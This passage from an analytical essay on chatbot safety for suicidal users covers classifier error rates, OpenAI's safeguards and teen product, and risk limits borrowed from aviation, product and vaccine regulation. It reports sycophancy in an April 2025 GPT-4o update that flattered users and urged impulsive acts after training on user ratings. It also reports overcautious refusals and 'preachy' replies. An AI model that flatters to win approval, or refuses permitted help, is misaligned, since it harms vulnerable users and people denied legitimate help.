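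The clinicians did not always agree with each other either. They reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair. How good this is depends on how often they approved. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If they each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71% would be hardly better than chance.

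### Precision, recall and the base rate

OpenAI describes the trade-off between missed crises and false alarms with two measures of a classifier. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Suppose the illustrative service checks all 10 million users each week with a classifier that catches 95% of the 15,000 in suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

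| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 14,250 | 750 | 15,000 |
| Not in crisis | 99,850 | 9,885,150 | 9,985,000 |
| Total | 114,100 | 9,885,900 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is 95%, but precision is 14,250/114,100, or 12.5%, so only about one flag in eight is right. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of users in crisis, is low. For every user in crisis there are 666 who are not, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are real cases. At the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 0.14% of users not in crisis if half its flags were to be right, and only about 0.016% if nine in ten were to be right.

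False-alarm rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per user. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 messages a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm that week, even though the classifier's error rate looks ten times lower than that of one that wrongly flags 1 in 100 users. If everyone on the service sent that many messages, about 950,000 people a week would get a false alarm, and only one flagged user in 68 would be in crisis.

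If the service counted every flagged user as being in crisis, it would put the share at 1.14%, nearly eight times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows its error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can change the estimate substantially. If it assumed that it wrongly flagged 0.95% of ordinary users when the true rate was 1%, it would estimate that 0.20% of users were in crisis instead of 0.15%. OpenAI's October report gives neither the precision nor the recall behind its own 0.15% estimate.

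### What should follow a flag

Seven false alarms for each correct flag may be too many or perfectly acceptable, depending on what the deployer does next. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if:

precision × benefit to a user in crisis > (1 − precision) × harm to a user who is not

Dividing the benefit of a correct flag by the harm of a false alarm gives the number of false alarms worth accepting for each correct flag. The benefits and harms below are invented, and the unit is the harm done by one needless hotline notice.

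| Response to a flag | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Acceptable false alarms per correct flag | Lowest acceptable precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone | 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Hotline notice | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Different model | 1,000 | 4 | 250 | 0.4% |
| Alert to a trusted contact | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 9% |
| Police visit | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 67% |

On these figures, a precision of 12.5% is high enough to justify every response except calling the police. A police visit would disturb a novelist flagged by mistake far more than a gentler tone, which they may not even notice. It can also go badly for someone who really is in crisis, which lowers its benefit. A deployer should therefore set a separate threshold for each response. With a single threshold, it will either withhold gentle replies from people who need them or send drastic help to people who don't.

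Human reviewers can catch false alarms before a drastic step, but they can't review every flag. At five minutes each, the service's 114,100 weekly flags would take about 9,500 hours, or 240 full-time reviewers. At the size of ChatGPT in October 2025, the same error rates would require 19,000 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Automated responses have to handle most flags, so that people can review the ones that might lead to a call or an alert.

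### Responses that OpenAI uses

OpenAI's safeguards range from adjusting a reply, which the user may not notice, to alerting other people. The mildest is safe completions, a training method introduced with GPT-5. The model helps as far as it safely can, perhaps with a partial or general answer, instead of refusing. A toxicology student might get the principle without the quantities, and would lose less than if the model had refused.

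ChatGPT can also switch a conversation to a different model. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that by October, sensitive conversations that began on a non-reasoning model went to GPT-5 Instant so that help would arrive sooner.

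In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and does not treat them as part of ChatGPT's general memory of the user. On the company's hard tests, safe responses late in a long conversation improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not say how often its models failed before or after. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which would still leave four in ten responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

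Earlier warning signs help by identifying a group of users with a higher base rate of crisis. Among users whom the illustrative service flagged last week, one in eight is in crisis, compared with one in 667 of all users. If those people are still in crisis this week, and the classifier's errors are independent, 93% of the users it flags a second time will be in crisis. Real errors are not independent, since a novelist who sets off the classifier this week will probably set it off again next week. A summary can also turn one false alarm into several by making replies more cautious for as long as the summary remains in use. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy.

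Age prediction is statistically easier than crisis detection because there are far more teenagers than people in crisis. OpenAI's system predicts age from the account's age, its active hours, usage patterns, topics and the user's stated age. Suppose that 10% of the illustrative service's users are under 18, and that an age classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 950,000 teenagers and 450,000 adults, so 68% of its flags would be right, even though its error rate among adults is five times the crisis classifier's error rate among ordinary users. Those 450,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted product. OpenAI's policy of choosing the under-18 version when a user's age is uncertain protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

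The most serious response open to an adult at risk of self-harm is an alert to someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
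3. Trained reviewers read the case, with a target of under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

The user's consent makes a false alarm less harmful, and the warning gives them a chance to speak to the contact first. An hour may still be too long, since 71% of the survivors in Simon and colleagues' study said they had acted within an hour of deciding to. The feature also can't help people who never turned it on, or those with nobody to nominate, who may be in the most danger.

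OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still mentions calling the police only about danger to others. The company goes further on self-harm by teenagers. Its October 2025 document allows it to share the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect a teenager.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined many of these measures in a teenage version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically applies this version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the age system estimates to be under 18. It restricts content on self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and it should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. Parents who link their account to their child's can get alerts in a few high-risk situations, and OpenAI added eating disorders to these.

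The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "unacceptable risk". After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted. In many days of testing, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The chatbot did refuse explicit sexual role play, and Tom Siegel, who led the work, told NPR that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and had better substance (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

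The parental alerts are in dispute. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count. Dividing two by 450 would give the recall only if every prompt had warranted its own alert. OpenAI objected that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked longer than that and still produced no alerts.

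Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the Institute suspects that they depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI may have designed them that way to limit false alarms, since repeated signs are more reliable than a single one. But the alerts would then miss a teenager who plainly asks for help once on a new account. That could be worse than offering no alerts, because a parent who has heard nothing may assume nothing is wrong. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute had already asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how often the alerts fail, how quickly they reach parents, and how many families have linked their accounts. A test on simulated teenagers can partly answer the first question but not the third.

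OpenAI published its first report on teenage users on the same day as the test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and that nearly half of those who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show that the reminder worked, because many long chats would have ended in those five minutes anyway.

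### The costs of caution

A refusal does the most damage to people who have no other source of help, as is true of many who confide in chatbots. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a 2025 survey of 499 American adults who had used chatbots and reported an ongoing mental health condition. Almost half used chatbots for mental health support. Of these, 90% gave accessibility as a main reason and 70% gave cost. Telling these people to see a therapist repeats advice they have probably already tried to follow.

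How a chatbot delivers a safe reply also matters. For *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Most said the chatbots had helped them, but some found the safety responses upsetting, because getting a scripted message instead of an answer felt like rejection when they were most vulnerable. Interviews with 19 volunteers can't establish how common this reaction is. A deployer could estimate it by counting how often users in distress stop writing right after a safety message, but wouldn't know whether those users had called the hotline or given up.

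Detecting distress also reduces privacy, because a deployer must scan conversations that many users consider private. After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it reviewed chats and might refer cases to the police, Futurism noted that the company's chief executive had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the same privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) argued that lawsuits predictably push companies towards more surveillance. Human reviewers also read chats for reasons other than safety. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that they were reading ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve the models.

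Surveillance can also make detection worse. If fear of an alert leads 10% of people in crisis to stop mentioning it, the illustrative service can no longer detect 1,500 people a week, twice as many as its classifier misses. Those people also lose whatever help the chatbot was giving them. This is a good reason to ask for consent before alerting anyone, as Trusted Contact does, and to tell users plainly what will and won't happen.

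Caution only irritates most adults, but there are a great many of them. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and said it was working on a version for adults. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers off AI until they are 18 would leave them unprepared. The company says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but teenagers would lose real help with schoolwork, and the Institute should weigh that loss when it advises keeping them all off ChatGPT.

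### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice had to decide whether to take away a version of GPT-4o that some users liked. The first case was an April 2025 update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began rolling it back on 28 April.

OpenAI released the update because it had tested well, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. This weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The former head of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company hadn't run the right tests.

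Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress. After a study of heavy users, safety researchers considered reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months. A break reminder places little burden on users, so the company could have tried it on much less evidence than it would need to alert the police.

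OpenAI now says that problems such as excessive agreeableness can block a launch. The change is sensible because users' ratings are a bad guide to this trade-off, as Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest. In those ratings, a flattering reply looks like a benefit and a tactful correction like a minor failure.

Withdrawing the whole model was more contentious. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Others told OpenAI they needed time to move creative work, or preferred the model's warmth. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models had gained more personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

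That share is small, but at ChatGPT's scale it could be several hundred thousand people, and it is close to the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A deployer can reasonably treat the two groups differently, because losing a favourite model is usually less serious than a suicidal crisis. But for someone who relied on GPT-4o for company every night, the loss may be more than a minor failure. OpenAI's two weeks' notice and options for a warmer style would have softened the loss for some of these users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model stayed available to outside developers after the retirement, so another deployer could go on offering it with weaker safeguards.

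### Evidence that chatbots help

Caution does more harm if it interrupts conversations that were helping. The best-known evidence that a chatbot can prevent suicides is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

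The survey has serious weaknesses. The participants were volunteers who had used Replika for at least a month, so it left out anyone who had died or had disliked Replika enough to quit. Suicidal thoughts often pass without help, and with no comparison group, the survey can't show whether Replika made the difference. The students answered in 2021, when Replika combined an early language model with scripted replies, so the result may not apply to current chatbots.

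Scaling up the three percent figure also gives absurd results if "halted suicidal thoughts" means "prevented a death". Three percent of the illustrative service's 10 million users is 300,000 people, but 10 million people would normally have about 900 suicides a year. The 30 students still deserve to be taken seriously, as do the families in the lawsuits. The students' accounts suggest that chatbots have helped some people through a crisis, but they don't show how many, or whether more people were harmed.

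There is stronger evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can relieve depression. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either a chatbot, Therabot, or a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half among the depressed participants who used Therabot, a much larger drop than on the waiting list. But unlike ChatGPT and Replika, Therabot was trained on material that clinicians had helped to write, and staff monitored its conversations and stepped in when necessary. People on a waiting list also know they aren't being treated, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is.

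### Warnings on antidepressants

American drug regulators faced a similar choice over antidepressants for young people. In 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 short trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. That October the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

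Because the trials assigned treatment at random, they provided much better evidence of a risk than anything yet available for chatbots, and researchers could compare that risk with the benefit. Bridge and colleagues (2007) pooled 27 trials and estimated that antidepressants caused one additional case of suicidal thoughts or attempts for every 143 young patients treated. Among those with depression, one additional patient improved for every 10 treated. That is about 14 improvements for each additional case, so the drugs do more good than harm unless one case outweighs 14 improvements.

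The FDA intended its antidepressant warnings to make doctors monitor young patients more closely, not stop treating them, but treatment fell anyway. Lu and colleagues (2014) measured the drop using records from 11 health plans in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was below its earlier trend by 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults, and 15% among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. A deployer's warning for teenagers may likewise put off adults.

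Researchers still disagree about whether suicides rose as a result. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) noted that the US youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, as concern about the drugs spread. Critics replied that most of the drop in prescriptions came later, so it could hardly have caused the increase. Lu and colleagues found no change in deaths but 22% more poisonings with psychiatric drugs among adolescents, which they took as a sign of more suicide attempts. Barber and colleagues (2014) objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of attempts, and that other national data showed no similar rise.

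Two later reviews reached opposite conclusions. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans and colleagues (2020) defended the warning, arguing that the trials were sound and the evidence that the warning caused harm was weak. Soumerai and colleagues (2024) looked only at studies that tracked trends before and after the warnings, and concluded that care had declined while poisonings and suicide deaths had increased. The evidence that treatment fell is strong, but the effect on deaths is much less certain because youth suicide is rare and many other things changed in the same years.

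The FDA warned the whole country at once, so nobody could compare patients whose doctors had seen the warning with similar patients whose doctors had not. A chatbot deployer can make a similar comparison by choosing at random which users get a new caution first. The deployer should count both the severe outputs the caution prevents and the people in distress who stop writing, since severe outputs could fall because fewer people are asking for help.

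## Risk thresholds from product safety

Regulators of aircraft, consumer goods and factories have long had to decide how often a product may do serious harm. Most of their rules require worse outcomes to be rarer. Many also set a tolerable risk, the level that a regulator or industry accepts in return for a product's benefits. A deployer could borrow one of these levels instead of choosing its own severity weight, but it would still have to decide whose risk to count and over what period.

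### Aircraft

The best-known strict limits are in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft. Engineers grade each way a system can fail by its effects, and the allowed probability of a failure falls as its effects get worse.

| Grade | Effect on passengers | Approximate upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
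| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

A deployer that copied this table would class a needless hotline notice as an inconvenience, so it could issue any number of them. It would class a failure that killed one user as hazardous, because a failure is catastrophic only if it kills at least two people.

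The figure of 1 in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

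The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, and it was based on what aircraft of the time already achieved. The FAA adds that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

No test could confirm such a rate directly because, by the rule of three, it would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers rely on backups instead. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, and expects engineers to look for shared causes that could disable a part and its backup together.

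Shared causes of failure are a serious problem for chatbots. Suppose a model on its own produces a severe output in 1 of every 10,000 crisis conversations, and a separate classifier misses 5% of crisis conversations. If their errors are independent, a severe output gets through in 1 of every 200,000. But the classifier may also miss a farewell letter that the model mistakes for a resignation. If the classifier misses half of the conversations that the model gets wrong, the rate is 1 in 20,000.

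The FAA doesn't require a failure probability for every system. Emergencies that lead to an evacuation vary too much for anyone to calculate how likely cabin safety equipment is to fail in them, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For complex software, it relies partly on checks of how engineers developed it. Like evacuations, a chatbot's behaviour over a month of conversations probably varies too much for anyone to calculate a failure rate, so aviation also offers a precedent for requiring specific safeguards instead.

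### Consumer products

When an EU country finds a dangerous product, it warns the others through an alert system called Safety Gate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) tells national authorities how to grade the risk:

1. Describe how the product could injure someone, in no more than five steps.
2. Grade the injury from 1 to 4.
3. Estimate the probability of each step over the product's lifetime, and multiply the probabilities together.
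4. Look up the result in a grid.

The grid amounts to these limits:

| Injury | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: first aid is enough | Under 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | Over 1 in 2 | Never |
| 2: recovery within six months | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Over 1 in 100 |
| 3: hospital treatment, lasting effects | Under 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Over 1 in 1,000 |
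| 4: possibly fatal | Under 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Over 1 in 10,000 |

This grid is a risk matrix, though its mostly tenfold steps avoid the worst faults of coarser ones. It also implies that one fatal injury counts for about 10,000 trivial ones, because a fatal injury stops being a low risk at 1 in a million and a trivial injury at 1 in 100. In aviation, the limits for catastrophic and minor failures differ by a factor of a million. Both ratios are far above those in the short scales for AI testing. But neither can be used to decide how many needless cautions are as bad as one severe output, because even the mildest injury in the grid is worse than reading an unneeded hotline number.

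The method accounts for vulnerable people partly by letting authorities assess separate scenarios for different users, since the type of user can change the severity of an injury. The scenario with the highest risk determines the grade. Authorities can also presume a serious risk without calculation for certain products, such as toys with small parts for children under three, even though most adults could handle these toys safely. The same presumption covers products likely to cause severe harm to people who cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves. Someone in a suicidal crisis could fit that description, although the regulation's examples are all physical hazards.

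The risk grade depends heavily on where the scenario begins. In the illustrative service, 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations has a severe output, and 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death. Someone who has a crisis conversation every week for a year faces a risk of death of about 1 in 190,000. If the product's "lifetime" is a year, that is a medium risk. If an assessor also included the 0.15% chance that a user is in crisis, the result would be 1 in 128 million, a low risk. The European Commission warns that each step can reduce the probability considerably and asks assessors to use the shortest path to harm, which supports the first calculation.

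### Workplace and public risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, measures the risk of death per person per year. These are the boundaries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Over 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | Stop the activity or make it safer, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
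| Tolerable | Between the limits | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Under 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing more, unless a further reduction is reasonably practicable |

For risks in the top region, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial accidents, calls for action "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle region, a company can reject a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If costs and benefits are weighted equally, the stricter classifier setting considered earlier is worthwhile when a needless caution costs users less than 2.8 cents. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit (an invented ratio), the deployer would have to adopt the setting unless a needless caution cost more than 8.5 cents.

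HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, the death rate among British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also acts on some risks far below its limits. In the late 1990s, the average risk to the British public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, because a low average can hide an unfair burden on a few people.

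HSE's planning advice also treats vulnerable people separately. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the yearly risk of death exceeds 10 in a million, and applies different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes. A deployer could likewise set one limit for ordinary users and another for users in crisis.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has no numerical limit for acceptable risk. The manufacturer sets its own criteria, then lists the device's hazards and estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause. It must first try to reduce unacceptable risks through the design, then through protective features, and only then through warnings. If a risk is still unacceptable and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer can assess whether the medical benefits outweigh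 it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep looking for new problems.

A hotline notice is among the weaker safeguards in this ranking because it resembles a warning. Training a model not to encourage suicide is a design change, and a crisis classifier is a protective feature.

ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own limits on acceptable risk, which makes sense because it covers devices as different as thermometers and heart valves. This also lets a company choose a limit that its product already meets. Regulators can challenge that choice when they review a device, but a company deploying a general chatbot could apply ISO 14971 without anyone else seeing its criteria.

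Under the standard, when nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and judges the risk from those. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, a related standard for medical software, went further and required manufacturers to assume that the software would fail. This approach is a sensible way to decide which parts of a system need the most care, but it leaves out frequency, so it can't help a deployer choose between two settings that both occasionally produce severe outputs.

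### Vaccines and medicines

Vaccines are a closer comparison, because millions of healthy people take them and a very small number suffer severe harm. In 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel blockage that can be fatal if untreated, compared with 1 of about 4,600 given a placebo. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance. In July 1999, after 15 reports of the condition, US health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Murphy and colleagues (2001) estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and the consensus estimate later became about 1 in 10,000.

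At that rate, vaccinating the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception. Rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in the hospital each year and killed a few dozen. On a simple count, the vaccine would have prevented far more harm than it caused. But American hospitals could treat most children with rotavirus, and officials were reluctant to injure healthy babies. In poor countries, rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and critics argued that withdrawing the vaccine led to more deaths there.

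The two vaccines that replaced RotaShield in the United States each went through trials with more than 60,000 infants. Like RotaShield, they cause intussusception, in 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants, but US officials still recommend them. Regulators accepted a risk two to ten times lower than the one that led to RotaShield's withdrawal, but no published limit separated the two risks.

The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine lost most of its American market over a much smaller risk. In April 2021, after about 6.8 million doses had been given, officials paused its use because six women had developed an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, 9 of them fatal, or about 3.2 cases and 0.5 deaths per million doses. The rate was highest among women in their thirties and forties,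 at about 8 cases per million. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not take another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise stay unvaccinated.

Half a death per million is below HSE's broadly acceptable level, and the vaccine almost certainly saved far more people than it killed. The FDA restricted it mainly because other vaccines gave similar protection without this risk. By the same reasoning, if a newer model does the same work with fewer severe outputs, a deployer can't defend keeping the old one just by showing that its severe outputs are very rare.

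In both cases, officials acted on a few reports, long before they knew the true rate. A deployer could also decide in advance how many severe outputs in a week would make it pause an update. If the threshold were six, the illustrative service, which averages 1.5 a week, would reach it by chance only about once in four years. A faulty update that would cause 150 a week if all users had it would almost certainly reach six even if only 10% did. The rule works only if reviewers find the severe outputs within days.

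European medicine labels use fixed terms for how often side effects occur. According to Vanderbilt Health, "very rare" means up to 1 in 10,000 people, and "rare" means up to 1 in 1,000. The terms don't determine whether a side effect is acceptable, which depends on its severity and on how ill the patients are. They also confuse people. Researchers at Vanderbilt found that four chatbots, when they gave numbers, used "rare" for side effects that affected up to 4% of people on average. A deployer that calls its severe outputs "very rare" should therefore also give the frequency as a number.

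### Applying the limits to the illustrative service

Among the service's 10 million users, a limit of 1 in a million per user per year would allow 10 deaths a year, and HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 1,000. That many people would normally have about 900 suicides a year, so a chatbot that doubled its users' suicide rate would still meet HSE's upper limit. As an average over all users, that limit is too lax to be useful.

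The service's 78 severe outputs a year cause an expected 0.078 deaths, which is well within both limits. But the assumed rate of severe outputs may be optimistic. A useful pessimistic case is 1 in 286, the lowest rate of harmful replies to suicidal messages that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found. These are the yearly risks of death under each assumption, depending on who bears them:

| Who bears the risk | 1 severe output in 10,000 crisis conversations | 1 in 286 |
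|---|---|---|
| All 10 million users equally | 1 in 128 million | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 780,000 users, each in crisis for one week | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 286,000 |
| The same 15,000 users, in crisis all year | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 5,500 |

Averaged over all users, the risk is broadly acceptable even in the pessimistic case. For people who are in crisis all year, it is tolerable in the optimistic case and unacceptable in the pessimistic one. The EU grid rates the risk to these people as medium in the optimistic case and serious in the pessimistic one. To apply either method, a deployer therefore needs to know how long its users' crises last, and a weekly figure like OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show this.

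Setting the limit per conversation changes the result again. Each user has about 1,040 conversations a year, so a limit of 1 death per million users per year is equivalent to about 1 per billion conversations. The service could meet that limit and still cause 10 deaths a year. If the same limit applied only to the 780,000 crisis conversations each year, it would allow one death in about 1,300 years. The service has one in about 13 years, which is 100 times the limit.

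The yearly risk to someone in a long crisis is the most informative of these measures because it covers the people in most danger and counts all their conversations. To lower that risk to 1 in a million for the same 15,000 users, the service would have to produce at most 15 severe outputs a year. It now produces 78, and the stricter classifier setting would reduce that to 26.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

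Product regulators usually have better evidence of what caused an injury than chatbot deployers do. Cases of intussusception clustered in the two weeks after an infant's first dose of RotaShield, which made the link much easier to establish. Suicides have no such obvious pattern around a chatbot conversation, and the figure of one death per 1,000 severe outputs is a guess. If the true figure is 1 in 125, every risk in the table above is eight times as high. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by limiting severe outputs instead of deaths, much as aviation limits failures instead of crashes. It can then check whether it meets the limit, although nobody can say with confidence how many deaths would still occur within it.

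Chatbots also have no agreed unit of exposure, but this is a weaker objection because the units in other industries are imperfect too. Aviation regulators chose flight hours and kept to them, although accidents are concentrated around take-off and landing. Chatbot deployers could also choose a unit and use it consistently.

Frequent model changes are harder to deal with. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, and a vaccine's formula seldom changes. A limit of 15 severe outputs a year equals 1 in 52,000 crisis conversations. By the rule of three, showing that the service meets this limit would take 156,000 crisis conversations without a severe output, or more than ten weeks of traffic. The deployer may have replaced the model by then. Importance sampling and gradual releases can shorten the wait, but a limit may have to apply to the deployer's whole process for testing and releasing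 models, as it does in part for aircraft software.

Users also differ far more in their risk than airline passengers do. Other regulators handle such differences with separate criteria. HSE can find a school on a map, but a deployer has to infer who is in crisis from what they write, and errors in that inference can make the risk look lower than it is. Only about one in eight of the users flagged by the service's classifier is in crisis. If the deployer calculated the risk for everyone flagged, the risk of 1 in 190,000 for users in crisis would become about 1 in 1.5 million, and the service would seem to meet the broadly acceptable limit for vulnerable users.

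A chatbot may save some of the same people it endangers. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering heating, lighting and life support. A limit on severe outputs doesn't count any suicides that a chatbot prevents, and a deployer might meet it by making the chatbot refuse to talk to suicidal people at all.

The best answer to this objection comes from medicine, where drug regulators count benefits, but normally only those that a controlled trial has demonstrated. No such trial has shown that general chatbots prevent suicide, so a deployer shouldn't offset its severe outputs with hypothetical lives saved. Even a proven benefit would not excuse severe outputs that the deployer could prevent without losing that benefit, as the Johnson & Johnson case suggests.

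### The FDA and chatbots for mental health

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked outside advisers about chatbots as a treatment for mental illness. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The committee discussed products intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition. Its chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, so the committee's advice doesn't directly apply to products such as ChatGPT.

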